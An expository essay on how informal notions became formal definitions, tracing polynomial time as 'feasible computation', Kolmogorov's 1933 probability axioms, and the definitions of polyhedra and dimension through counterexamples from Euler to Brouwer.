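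Unlike narrower limits, polynomial time is also stable across machines. A Turing machine with several tapes can check whether a word reads the same backwards in time proportional to its length, but a one-tape machine needs time proportional to the length squared. An idealized modern computer, which can directly access any part of its memory, is faster still on some tasks. A several-tape machine can imitate *T* steps of that computer in about *T*³ steps, and a one-tape machine can imitate *T* steps of the several-tape machine in about *T*². A program that takes *n*² steps on the modern computer therefore takes at most about *n*¹² on one tape, which is far slower but still polynomial.

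Cobham also characterized the polynomial-time functions without mentioning machines. Primitive recursion on the number one million can take a million steps. Cobham's version takes one step for each binary digit, which makes 20 steps for a million, and it limits how large the results can get. In 1992 Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook replaced this size limit with a rule that the result of a recursion can be used as data but cannot determine how many times another recursion runs. The functions defined this way are again exactly the polynomial-time ones. This equivalence is more striking than one between two kinds of Turing machine, because the rule contains no polynomial limit.

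### Where feasibility and polynomial time differ

A method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length 10. Closure under composition makes such cases unavoidable. If six quadratic methods run in sequence, each on the longest possible output of the one before, the whole sequence can take *n*⁶⁴ steps. Anyone who accepts that quadratic methods are feasible, and that feasible methods always combine into feasible methods, has to accept that this sequence is feasible too.

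Ladha and colleagues reply that very high powers rarely matter in practice. Logicians can construct problems that require them, but the problems people want to solve usually turn out to have much faster methods. For factoring polynomials, for example, researchers reduced a running time of about *n*⁸ to about *n*³. This is a good reason to find P useful, but it depends on which problems people have studied, and the definition of P does not guarantee that the pattern will hold for others.

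Linear programming, the problem of maximizing a quantity such as profit under linear constraints, shows that the formal definition can include impractical methods and exclude practical ones. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 takes exponential time on the worst inputs but usually finishes quickly in practice. Leonid Khachiyan later found a polynomial-time method that was too slow to use. Because the definition is based on worst-case running time, for a few years it favoured Khachiyan's method over the one practitioners relied on. Narendra Karmarkar found a faster polynomial-time method in 1984.

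Defining feasible computation as polynomial time also leaves open whether a feasible method may make random choices. In 1980 Rabin published a fast randomized test for whether a number is prime, when nobody had a deterministic polynomial-time test that they could prove correct. BPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a randomized machine can answer in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third. Repeating the calculation and taking the majority answer makes the error probability as small as anyone likes, so it would be odd to call such methods infeasible. Most experts once believed that BPP was larger than P, and most now believe that the two are equal, but nobody has proved it. Cobham had suggested that primality testing might be infeasible, but in 2004 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a deterministic polynomial-time test.

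Quantum computers pose a similar problem. In theory they can factor whole numbers in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers. If no such method exists and engineers can build large quantum computers, P is too narrow. Leonid Levin instead takes the stability of polynomial time as a reason to think nobody can build them.

What people call feasible also depends on what they are doing. In property testing, where researchers try to learn about a huge object from a small sample, even reading the whole input counts as infeasible. But many people would call it feasible to compute the *n*th Fibonacci number, since it takes only repeated addition, even though just writing the answer takes time exponential in the length of the input. When *n* is a million, the input has 20 binary digits and the answer has about 690,000.

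These cases explain why Kreisel's argument doesn't carry over directly to P. It would work only if everyone agreed that polynomial-time methods are feasible and that feasible methods run in polynomial time, and there are serious objections to both claims.

### Turing's argument with a limited clerk

Ladha and colleagues ask whether the better arguments for the Church-Turing thesis could fill this gap. They take Turing's analysis of a person calculating on paper and limit the person to a feasible amount of paper and number of steps. Every stage of Turing's argument still works, and the result is a Turing machine with a feasible time limit, but the argument doesn't show that this limit is a polynomial. This version has to draw a line among finite quantities, while Turing only had to distinguish the finite from the infinite.

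Robin Gandy extended Turing's analysis to physical machines in 1980, using limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. In the feasible version of this analysis, a Turing machine imitating a device that takes *f*(*n*) steps needs about *f*(*n*)² steps. To call the imitation feasible, Ladha and colleagues must assume that squaring a feasible limit on steps gives another feasible limit. Even with that assumption, they cannot show that the limit is a polynomial.

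Their version of Kripke's argument replaces first-order logic with PV, a formal theory that Cook introduced in 1975 and whose function symbols stand for exactly the polynomial-time functions. The argument then depends on PV capturing feasible mathematical reasoning. The existing reasons to think it does assume that feasible means polynomial-time, which is the claim at issue. Without that assumption, other formal theories also fit the informal description.

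Ladha and colleagues think this failure is unavoidable. Suppose an argument as convincing as Turing's showed that a person with limited resources can solve exactly the problems in P. They think the same reasoning would show that the same person with a coin to flip can solve exactly the problems in BPP, and would have to explain whether the coin helps. That would settle whether P equals BPP, a question specialists have failed to answer for decades and a philosophical analysis is unlikely to resolve.

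This reasoning is persuasive if "feasible" covers whatever people can do in practice, including tossing coins, because a proof that the feasible problems are exactly those in P would then also prove that BPP is contained in P. It is weaker if "feasible" excludes coin tosses, because we could then know that one informal notion matches P and another matches BPP without knowing whether the two notions are the same. So the open problem makes it hard to defend P as the only correct account of feasibility, though it does not rule out every argument for P.

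### A fruitful definition without a settled notion

The definition has still been extremely fruitful. It made it possible to state the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Cryptographers also build on it. Some define knowledge as something infeasible to find, and can then prove that a person can show they have a secret without revealing it. These results are about polynomial time, so they hold even if "feasible" has other legitimate meanings.

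Stability across machines is weaker evidence that P matches the informal notion than it first appears. Computer scientists claim this stability only for "reasonable" machines, and they often count a machine as reasonable if a Turing machine can imitate it with at most a polynomial slowdown. The stability therefore results partly from how they chose the machines.

Quasipolynomial limits, such as 2 raised to the power (log *n*)², also survive composition and a change of machine. They grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential like 2ⁿ. The best known method for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem that Edmonds had suggested might be infeasible, runs in quasipolynomial time. We cannot use closure and stability to decide whether to count this method as feasible.

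Independent discovery was also a poor guide to whether the notion was settled. Von Neumann had distinguished polynomial from exponential methods in 1953, and Gödel asked him in a 1956 letter how far one could improve on brute-force search. Cobham and Edmonds also saw that the distinction mattered. An observer who knew this in 1965 could reasonably have predicted that computer scientists would adopt polynomial time, but would have had little reason to expect them to agree that it was the right definition of "feasible".

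## Probability, 1900 to 1933: axioms that waited for measure theory

Post, Turing and Cobham stated their definitions with mathematics that had been available for years, but the standard definition of probability needed newer tools. In *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation of his 1933 German book, the *Grundbegriffe*, Andrei Kolmogorov (1950) wrote that his task would have been "a rather hopeless one" before Henri Lebesgue's theories of measure and integration. Measure theory extends length, area and volume to sets much more complicated than intervals and solids. But Lebesgue announced his theory of integration in 1901, and the delay of about thirty years before the *Grundbegriffe* still needs explaining.

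### Equally likely cases

Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Abraham De Moivre in 1718 defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases in which it happens divided by the total number of equally likely cases. Two dice can fall in 36 ways, and six of these add to seven, so the probability of a seven is 1/6. De Moivre derived two rules from the definition. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. When there were infinitely many cases, mathematicians compared lengths or areas instead of counting.

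The definition gives no way to tell which cases are equally likely. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side if it passes closer to the centre. There are at least three ways to calculate the probability.

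1. Choose both endpoints at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
2. Choose a direction at random, then a distance from the centre between zero and the full radius. Half of these distances are short enough, so the probability is 1/2.
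3. Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. It has to fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each answer is correct for one way of drawing the chord, and the words "at random" do not specify which. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) explains that good probabilists could resolve other puzzles in Bertrand's book, but that the confusion made people dissatisfied with the classical theory. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1912 that "one can hardly give a satisfactory definition of probability".

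David Hilbert presented 23 open problems in Paris in 1900. The sixth was to find axioms, on the model of geometry, for the parts of physics where mathematics mattered most, and he named probability and mechanics in particular. The demand for axioms was therefore public 33 years before Kolmogorov's book. But Hilbert did not say that any mathematics was missing. The axioms he cited came from Georg Bohlmann's lectures on life insurance and restated De Moivre's two rules. British statisticians did not share the demand, because they reasoned directly about frequencies and had little interest in the mathematical theory.

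### What measure theory made it possible to state

Émile Borel began measure theory in his doctoral dissertation of 1894. His central idea was to cover a set with infinitely many intervals and add up their lengths. For example, the fractions between 0 and 1 can be put in a list, even though there is a fraction between any two points. If the first is covered with an interval of length 1/200, the second with one of length 1/400, the third with one of length 1/800, and so on, the lengths add up to 1/100. The same method works with any total, however small, so the set of fractions has length zero. Borel pointed out in 1905 that the new theory justified Poincaré's intuition that a point chosen at random on a line segment has probability zero of being a fraction.

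This kind of argument relies on countable additivity, the rule that the measure of a whole is the sum of the measures of its separate parts, even when the list of parts is endless. In 1909 Borel made the rule central to probability theory. Bernoulli had proved that after a large, fixed number of tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads is very probably close to one half. Borel considered the binary digits of a number chosen at random between 0 and 1, which behave like coin tosses, and claimed that with probability one the share of 1s tends to one half as the digits go on forever. Any finite stretch of digits can continue in a way that reaches this limit or in a way that does not, so the probability follows from countable additivity but not from the addition rule for finitely many events alone.

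Borel was uneasy about this use of measure theory. He saw nothing absurd in an infinite sequence of zero probabilities adding up to more than zero, so he avoided a general appeal to countable additivity and gave an imperfect proof. Georg Faber in 1910 and Felix Hausdorff in 1914 gave rigorous proofs based on measure.

Lebesgue's theory still concerned points in ordinary space. In 1913 Johann Radon extended it to any countably additive way of spreading a quantity over such a space, and in 1915 Maurice Fréchet observed that much of Radon's reasoning works for any set of objects, including a set of functions. This matters for probability because the outcome of a random process may be a whole curve, such as the path of a pollen grain jostled in water. Percy Daniell and Norbert Wiener gave the first substantial examples around 1920, and Wiener could then prove that such a path is continuous with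 probability one.

The last tool was the Radon-Nikodym theorem, which Otton Nikodym proved in 1930, generalizing work by Lebesgue and Radon. Suppose two measures are defined on the same sets, and the first is zero wherever the second is. Then some weighting of the points turns the second measure into the first. Kolmogorov used the theorem to define probabilities conditional on events that have probability zero.

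### The axiom systems before Kolmogorov's

Several mathematicians answered Hilbert's call while these tools were being developed. Most of their systems lacked either countable additivity or enough generality.

| Author | Year | Starting point | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georg Bohlmann | 1901 | De Moivre's two rules, renamed axioms | anything beyond the classical rules |
| Rudolf Laemmel | 1904 | the same two rules | a definition of independence, which his multiplication rule required |
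| Ugo Broggi | 1907 | a certain event has probability one; the addition rule | countable additivity as a separate axiom |
| Sergei Bernstein | 1917 | judgements that propositions are equally likely | probability as a basic concept, since he had to derive the numbers |
| Antoni Łomnicki | 1923 | a density spread over part of ordinary space | outcomes such as functions |
| Hugo Steinhaus | 1923 | countably additive probabilities for endless coin tossing | other kinds of experiment |
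| Stanisław Ulam and Zbigniew Łomnicki | 1932 | a countably additive measure on any set | conditional probability |

Broggi, who wrote his dissertation under Hilbert, left out countable additivity because he thought it followed from the ordinary addition rule. The long-run share of whole numbers that belong to a given set is a counterexample. Even and odd numbers each have a share of one half, and together they have a share of one, as the ordinary rule requires. But countable additivity fails, because each single number has a share of zero while all of them together have a share of one.

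Steinhaus avoided this mistake. He matched each infinite sequence of tosses with a number written in binary. The sequences that begin with three particular results correspond to an interval of length 1/8, which is also their probability. He showed that his axioms for coin tossing were the axioms for Lebesgue measure in different words, so theorems about length also applied to the probabilities of coin tosses.

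Bernstein had a different aim, and Kolmogorov grouped his system with others that express probability through more basic concepts to stay close to experience. Kolmogorov said that his own choice of basic concepts was the simplest. In 1922 the statistician Evgeny Slutsky had proposed dropping both equal likelihood and the word "probability" from the mathematics. He would start with numbers attached to cases and require only that when a case is subdivided, the numbers for its parts add up to the original number.

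In 1927 Kolmogorov sketched a general theory of measure that contained most of the mathematics of his later book, though it treated probability as a special case. Francesco Cantelli published an abstract theory in 1932, probably without having seen Kolmogorov's sketch, which had appeared in Russian. Shafer and Vovk conclude that the project "was in the air". An observer could have noticed this convergence no earlier than about 1929, at most four years before Kolmogorov's book appeared.

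### Kolmogorov's six axioms

Kolmogorov started with a set *E* of possible outcomes and a collection of subsets of *E*, which he called events. If a coin is tossed twice, *E* contains HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event "both tosses agree" is the set containing HH and TT. His axioms are as follows, in slightly modernized notation.

1. If *A* and *B* are events, then so are "*A* or *B*", "*A* and *B*", and "*A* but not *B*".
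2. The whole set *E* is an event.
3. Each event *A* has a probability *P*(*A*), which is a number no smaller than zero.
4. *P*(*E*) = 1.
5. If *A* and *B* have no outcome in common, then *P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*).
6. If *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃, … are events that each contain the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then *P*(*A*ₙ) tends to zero as *n* grows.

Kolmogorov's axioms no longer assume that outcomes are equally likely. Any four non-negative numbers that add up to one can be the probabilities of HH, HT, TH and TT, so the axioms cover a biased coin as well as a fair one. The multiplication rule is no longer an axiom, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. Kolmogorov defined the probability of *B* given *A* as *P*(*A* and *B*)/*P*(*A*) when *P*(*A*) is above zero.

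Given the other five, the sixth axiom is equivalent to countable additivity. Suppose we could draw a whole number with every number equally likely, and let *A*ₙ be the event that the number is larger than *n*. No number is larger than every *n*, so the axiom requires *P*(*A*ₙ) to tend to zero. But each number would have probability zero, which makes *P*(*A*ₙ) equal to one for every *n*. The axioms therefore rule out such a draw. Kolmogorov admitted that it was "almost impossible to elucidate" what the sixth axiom means in experience, because people can observe only finitely many events. He adopted it because it had proved useful in very different kinds of research, a quality Carnap later called fruitfulness.

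Bertrand's three answers come from three ways of drawing a random chord. Each way gives a different *P* on the set of chords, and all three satisfy every axiom, so the axioms alone don't determine the answer. Anyone who asks the question now has to say which *P* they mean.

Fréchet said in 1937 that Kolmogorov's achievement was to bring known ideas together and take responsibility for saying nothing more was needed. Shafer and Vovk largely agree, adding that Kolmogorov had the authority to say so because he had proved definitive versions of the main limit theorems. A reviewer for the Mathematical Association of America thinks Kolmogorov's book was probably more original than its preface suggests.

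### Conditioning on a great circle

Kolmogorov's treatment of conditional probability was the newest part of the book, and it cleared up another of Bertrand's puzzles. Bertrand chose two points at random on a sphere and asked how likely they are to be within a sixth of a degree of each other. One answer is the fraction of the sphere that lies that close to the first point, about 2.1 millionths. For the other answer, Bertrand fixed the great circle through both points, a circle the size of the equator. It contains 2,160 arcs of a sixth of a degree, and two of them touch the first point, so the probability appears to be 2/2160, more than 400 times larger.

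Borel found the error in 1909. The great circles through the first point crowd together near it and are furthest apart 90 degrees away. A thin bundle of them therefore has much more area around the 90-degree mark than near the first point, so the second point is more likely to fall there.

The formula for conditional probability doesn't help, because a circle has no area and the formula would divide zero by zero. An alternative is to shrink a thin region around the circle, but the answer then depends on the region's shape. For example, if a random point on a globe turns out to lie on the circle formed by the Greenwich meridian and the meridian opposite, the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator depends on which neighbouring circles form the thin region.

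- If the neighbours are other meridians, which meet at the poles, the region is widest at the equator and the probability is 1/2.
- If they are great circles that all cross at the two points where this one meets the equator, the region is narrowest there and the probability is about 13%.
- If they run parallel to the circle, the region has almost constant width and the probability is 1/3, the same as the share of the circle's length.

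Kolmogorov solved the problem by defining conditional probability for a whole family of circles at once. His conditional probability is a function that assigns a number to each circle, chosen so that its average over any group of circles with positive probability equals the ordinary conditional probability for that group. The Radon-Nikodym theorem guarantees that such a function exists, and that any two such functions differ only on circles whose total probability is zero. A single circle has probability zero, so its number has no meaning apart from the family. In a passage that Shafer and Vovk quote, Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero is inadmissible.

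Specifying a family is not always enough. In 1959 Paul Lévy divided the numbers between 0 and 1 into classes, putting two numbers in the same class if their difference is a rational number. If someone picks a number at random and learns its class, Kolmogorov's definition allows the probability to remain evenly spread over the whole interval, so the class known to contain the number has probability zero. Lévy rejected the question because no real measurement could reveal the class. Borel had also wanted the measurement described realistically, and Shafer and Vovk think a requirement of this kind is needed to exclude nonsense.

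### How much was visible in 1915

An observer in 1915 had good reasons to connect probability with measure theory. Broggi had used Lebesgue measure in his dissertation, Borel had linked the two subjects, and Hausdorff's 1914 textbook treated Lebesgue measure as probability. Fréchet had just published an abstract version of measure theory. Looking back in 1937, he thought all the elements needed for the axioms had been available since 1909.

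Shafer and Vovk believe the time was "not yet ripe in 1915" for a general theory of probability on spaces of functions, because there were no interesting examples. The American mathematician Theophil Hildebrandt complained in 1917 that the known uses of Fréchet's integral were trivial, since they all reduced to infinite sums or to integrals in ordinary space. Wiener's work later removed that objection. The war also delayed progress, since the French army mobilized Fréchet in August 1914 and he was still in uniform in 1919.

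So the observer could have named measure theory as relevant, but would have had trouble showing that its most abstract form was what probability needed. The length of the lag also depends on which tool one counts from. Kolmogorov's book came 32 years after Lebesgue's announcement, 18 years after Fréchet's abstract theory and only three years after Nikodym's theorem. Counted from Nikodym, the response looks quick, but nobody in 1915 could have known that the theorem would matter. Even in 1937, the book's admirers did not mention the part that used the theorem.

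The first five axioms use only sets and addition, and Broggi had two of them in 1907. Mathematicians could have axiomatized probability for finitely many events without measure theory, much as Carnap's observers could define "warmer" before they could measure temperature. Such axioms could not have covered Borel's theorem or random paths.

Mathematicians took about another twenty years to accept the axioms. Mark Kac, then a student of Steinhaus in Lwów, remembered finding the book "awesomely abstract". At a conference in Geneva in 1937, William Feller called the axioms the starting point for most modern theoretical work, but other speakers hardly used them. The axioms became dominant only after the Second World War, once Joseph Doob and others had fixed the theory's treatment of continuous-time processes.

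### What the axioms leave open

The axioms leave the meaning of probability open. Areas also satisfy them if the total area is one, though areas are not chances. Carnap criticized writers who thought they had explicated probability when they had only axiomatized it, and his criticism applies to anyone who stops at the six axioms. In 1939 the philosopher Ernest Nagel listed nine possible interpretations. Bruno de Finetti held that probability was subjective. Kolmogorov thought it concerned frequencies, and he took much of his account of how to apply the theory from Richard von Mises, who had tried to build probability on random sequences.

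Kolmogorov gave this account in two pages of his book, using two principles. If an experiment is repeated many times, one can be practically certain that an event's frequency will be close to its probability. If an event's probability is very small, one can be practically certain that it will not happen in a single trial. He used frequencies to justify the first five axioms. For example, when two events cannot both happen, the number of times either happens is the sum of their separate counts, so it is natural for their probabilities to add too.

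The sixth axiom fits this account less well. Kolmogorov remarked that an event of probability zero might still occur in a long enough series of trials. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026) applies the axioms to the whole series as well as to each trial. The first five axioms alone allow an event that has probability zero on every trial but is certain to occur eventually, if the number of trials is not fixed in advance. With the sixth axiom, the probability that it ever occurs is zero.

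## Polyhedra and dimension: definitions shaped by counterexamples

Bertrand's random chords made mathematicians dissatisfied with the classical definition of probability, but didn't show them how to replace it. In geometry, awkward examples sometimes helped them find a better definition, because they could trace the examples to a particular hidden assumption. This happened with polyhedra (solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids) and with dimension, the property that distinguishes a line from a surface and a surface from a solid.

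### Euler's formula and its exceptions

In 1750 Leonhard Euler was trying to classify polyhedra. Polygons are easy to sort by number of sides, but the number of faces isn't enough to sort polyhedra, since a cube and a pyramid with a five-sided base both have six. Euler therefore counted the vertices (corners) and edges too, and found that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The formula held for the prisms, pyramids and other solids he checked.

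In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a proof, which goes as follows for the cube.

1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This leaves 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each remaining face. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total is still 1, since 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Restoring the face cut out at the start makes the total 2.

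Simon Lhuilier published two exceptions in 1812–13. One was a cube with a cubic cavity inside, an idea he got from a friend's mineral collection, which contained crystals enclosed in other, translucent crystals. It has the vertices, edges and faces of two cubes, so 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The other was a picture frame made of four pieces with slanting joints at the corners, for which 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. In 1832 Johann Hessel added a pair of tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) joined along an edge, for which 6 − 11 + 8 = 3.

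In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), Imre Lakatos turned this history into a classroom dialogue whose pupils defend positions that real mathematicians had taken. He distinguished several ways of responding to a counterexample.

Some mathematicians rejected the example, a move Lakatos called monster-barring. Ernest de Jonquières argued in 1890 that the cube with a cavity is two polyhedra, because a point can't move continuously over its whole surface. He needed a different rule to exclude the picture frame. Richard Baltzer had gone further in 1860 and suggested reserving the name "polyhedron" for solids that satisfy the formula. The formula then has no exceptions, but only because it is true by definition.

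Others restricted the theorem. They could limit it to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes, but this excludes many dented solids that satisfy the formula. They could also list the exceptions, but Lhuilier's list omitted Hessel's tetrahedra.

Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and make it a condition of the theorem. Cauchy had assumed, without noticing, that every polyhedron can be stretched flat once a face is removed. The cube with a cavity can't be flattened this way because it has an inner and an outer surface, and removing a face from one leaves the other closed. The picture frame can't be flattened either, because of the hole through its middle.

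Cauchy had also assumed that a line drawn across a face divides it in two. A picture frame sawn from a single board has a ring-shaped front and back. A cut from the inner edge of a ring to the outer edge leaves the ring in one piece, so it adds an edge but no face. The frame has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so it satisfies the formula even though Cauchy's proof doesn't apply.

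The proof works once both assumptions are stated as conditions, and the exceptions become examples of a wider law. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) gives this law as *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*g*, where *g* is the number of tunnels through the surface. The jointed picture frame has one tunnel, so its *V* − *E* + *F* is 0.

This law is exact, but mathematicians still had to choose what to call a polyhedron. In 1809 Louis Poinsot had noticed that the formula fails for a spiky solid whose faces are 12 five-pointed stars. It has 12 vertices and 30 edges, so the total is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. If each visible triangle counts as a separate face, the same solid has 32 vertices, 90 edges and 60 faces, and the total is 2. Whether the solid is a counterexample therefore depends on whether a star counts as a single polygon, and geometers disagreed about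 that throughout the nineteenth century.

### Lakatos's version and the actual history

Lakatos called his dialogue "rationally reconstructed" history and put the real events in footnotes. Bağçe and Başkent accept that the dialogue departs from what happened, but don't think this damages his case, because he was interested in how theories change. The departure does matter to anyone looking for signs that a notion is ripe for formalization, because the dialogue leaves out the delays in the real history.

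In Lakatos's classroom dialogue, a new definition follows each counterexample within minutes, but according to his footnotes, Jonquières proposed his definitions nearly 80 years after Lhuilier's paper. Joseph Gergonne, who edited the journal that published the paper, claimed to have known Lhuilier's exceptions already, and Hessel rediscovered the cube with a cavity twenty years later. Yet Poinsot still did not know of the picture frame in 1858, and Jonquières wrote in 1890 that Cauchy's proof should have ended all doubt. The dialogue also changes the order of events, since Poinsot published his star-shaped exception before Cauchy's proof. By 1832 an observer could have found all these exceptions in print, several of them discovered more than once, but no agreement on what to do about them.

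*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) raises a different objection, that proofs and refutations are not the main way mathematicians come to change which properties they treat as central. It accepts that they may have good reasons for such changes. The solids that satisfy Euler's formula, for example, turned out to include an important class, those that can be deformed into a sphere. The history of dimension is a useful test of the objection because two counterexamples with well-known dates dominate it.

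### What Cantor and Peano refuted

By the 1870s mathematicians were working with spaces of any number of dimensions. They mostly took for granted that the dimension of a space is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point in it, such as one for a line and two for a square. Johnson (1979) calls this the coordinate idea in *The Problem of the Invariance of Dimension*.

In January 1874 Georg Cantor asked Richard Dedekind whether the points of a square could be matched one to one with the points of a line. A friend in Berlin told Cantor that the question was absurd. In June 1877 Cantor sent Dedekind a matching that takes digits alternately from the two coordinates. The point with coordinates 0.4815… and 0.7392… goes to 0.47831952…, and reading every other digit recovers each coordinate.

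Dedekind found a gap within two days. The decimals 0.3000… and 0.2999… are the same number, so Cantor used only the form without trailing zeros. But 0.478310507090… then splits into 0.481579… and 0.730000…, and if the zeros continue, the second number has the form he excluded. Some points on the line therefore had no partner. Cantor sent a more complicated proof three days later. Johnson points out that an easier repair is to attach each zero to the next nonzero digit and move them together. The example then has the units 4, 7, 8, 3, 1, 05, 07, 09, … and splits into 0.48107… and 0.730509….

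Cantor had shown that one coordinate is enough to identify any point in a square, or in a space of any finite dimension. He concluded that the difference between dimensions must be something other than the number of coordinates. Dedekind replied that earlier geometers had tacitly assumed that coordinates change continuously. Cantor's matching breaks this assumption. The number 0.5, written as 0.4999…, goes to a point on the top edge of the square, at height 0.999…, while numbers just above 0.5 go to points near the bottom. Dedekind conjectured that every one-to-one matching between spaces of different dimensions has to be discontinuous.

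*The Crisis of Intuition* (Beham, 2010) reports that five mathematicians soon tried to prove this, and that by the 1880s most of their colleagues believed at least one had succeeded. But none of the proofs worked beyond three dimensions.

In 1890 Giuseppe Peano described a continuous path that passes through every point of a square, so a moving point can trace a surface. This refuted another informal account, dating from antiquity, in which a moving point traces a line and a moving line traces a surface.

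David Hilbert drew a version of such a path later that year. He divided the line into four equal parts and the square into four smaller squares, and assigned the parts to the squares so that consecutive parts went to squares that share a side. He then repeated this within each part, without end. After ten rounds, each piece of the line is about a millionth of the line's length, and its square has sides about a thousandth as long as the original square's. Nearby points on the line therefore go to nearby points in the square, and the path reaches every point because the small squares cover the whole square. But the centre of the original square belongs to all four of the first smaller squares, so the path must pass through it more than once.

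Dedekind's conjecture concerned matchings that are both one-to-one and continuous. Cantor's one-to-one matching did not refute it because the matching is not continuous. Peano's continuous path did not refute it either, because the path passes through some points more than once.

### Brouwer's theorem

For a line segment and a square, the conjecture has a short proof. Removing a point from the middle of the segment breaks it in two, but removing any single point from a square leaves it in one piece. A one-to-one matching that is continuous in both directions keeps connected things connected, so it can't turn the segment into the square. This argument doesn't distinguish a square from a cube, because both stay connected when a point is removed.

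L. E. J. Brouwer found a proof for every number of dimensions in 1910 and published it in 1911. Johnson attributes his success to new ideas that Brouwer introduced into topology, the study of properties that survive continuous deformation. Kolmogorov could borrow measure theory from others, but Brouwer invented his methods while solving the problem, so nobody could have pointed to them beforehand as a sign that it was ripe.

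The theorem shows that the dimensions of ordinary coordinate spaces are well defined, but mathematicians still needed a definition of dimension for other sets of points. Cantor had already told Dedekind in July 1877 that it might make sense to assign a dimension to figures made of disconnected pieces.

### Cutting and covering

Henri Poincaré proposed a definition of dimension in 1903 and developed it in 1912. It takes a surface to cut a solid in two, a line to cut a surface, and a point to cut a line. In general, a space has *n* dimensions if spaces of *n* − 1 dimensions can cut it. Poincaré mainly wanted to explain why physical space has three dimensions, and his definition, taken literally, gives wrong answers for some figures. If two solid cones touch only at their tips, removing that one point separates them, so the definition would make the figure one-dimensional.

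Brouwer criticized Poincaré's definition and published a better one in 1913. It requires a separating set between any two closed sets (sets that include their boundary) with no point in common. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension theory*, Pavel Urysohn and Karl Menger arrived at a similar definition in 1921, independently of Brouwer and of each other. Their definition separates a single point from a closed set.

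- The empty set has dimension −1.
- A space has dimension at most *n* if every point lies in arbitrarily small regions whose boundaries have dimension at most *n* − 1.
- The dimension of a space is the smallest *n* for which this is true.

A single point has dimension 0, because the region consisting of the point itself has no boundary. On a line, each point lies in short intervals, and the boundary of an interval is two points, which have dimension 0. The line therefore has dimension at most 1. It doesn't have dimension 0, because every small region of a line has a boundary.

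In a plane, each point lies in small discs bounded by circles. A circle, like a line, has dimension 1 because any short piece of it ends in two points. The plane therefore has dimension at most 2. It can't have dimension 1, because scattered points can't enclose a region of the plane. In higher dimensions, it takes theorems like Brouwer's to show that boundaries of lower dimension never suffice.

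This definition also gives the right answer for the two cones. Most of their points lie in small balls whose boundaries are surfaces, so the cones have dimension 3. The definition applies to Cantor's disconnected sets too. The fractions on a line have dimension 0, because the endpoints of an interval with irrational ends are not fractions, so the interval has no boundary within the set.

Henri Lebesgue started from a different idea in 1911. In an ordinary brick wall, where each row is offset from the one below, at most three bricks meet at any point of the wall's face. Any other way of dividing the face into small enough pieces will also make at least three meet somewhere. On a line, only two pieces need to meet. In *n* dimensions the number is *n* + 1, so the dimension is one less than the number of small pieces that must meet somewhere. Lebesgue's first proof was incomplete, and Brouwer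 gave the first rigorous one.

The definitions based on cutting and covering agree on all separable metric spaces, which include every figure in ordinary space. In a separable metric space, any two points have a distance and some sequence of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Outside this class the definitions can differ. For example, the Urysohn-Menger dimension can be smaller than the one derived from Brouwer's definition, though never larger. The University of Mississippi's *Dimension of a Space* adds that there is no satisfactory theory of dimension for spaces whose structure doesn't come from any distance.

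Topological dimension also ignores size. Removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever, leaves a set with topological dimension 0. In 1918 Felix Hausdorff introduced another definition, which does depend on distances and gives the same set a dimension of about 0.63. Mathematicians use both definitions, for different purposes.

### Which examples mattered

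Euler's prisms and pyramids made people more confident in his formula but didn't change anyone's idea of a polyhedron. Familiar figures didn't help settle the definition of dimension either. Counting coordinates, imagining moving points and thinking about cuts all give the same dimensions for a line, a square and a cube, so more figures like these couldn't have shown which account was better. Cantor's matching of the points of a line with those of a square ruled out the coordinate account, and Peano's path through every point of a square ruled out the account based on moving points.

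Cantor's and Peano's counterexamples made it clear that dimension needed a definition and gave later researchers two hard cases to test one against, but the idea of using boundaries had other origins. Bernard Bolzano's definition, published in 1851 after his death, was already close to Urysohn and Menger's. He compared each point with its neighbours at a small fixed distance. On a line these neighbours are separate points, on a surface they form a line, and in a solid they form a surface. Beham reports that Bolzano's definition remained largely unnoticed. Poincaré had started from a question about physical space. This history supports the objection that refutations aren't the main way mathematicians acquire new concepts.

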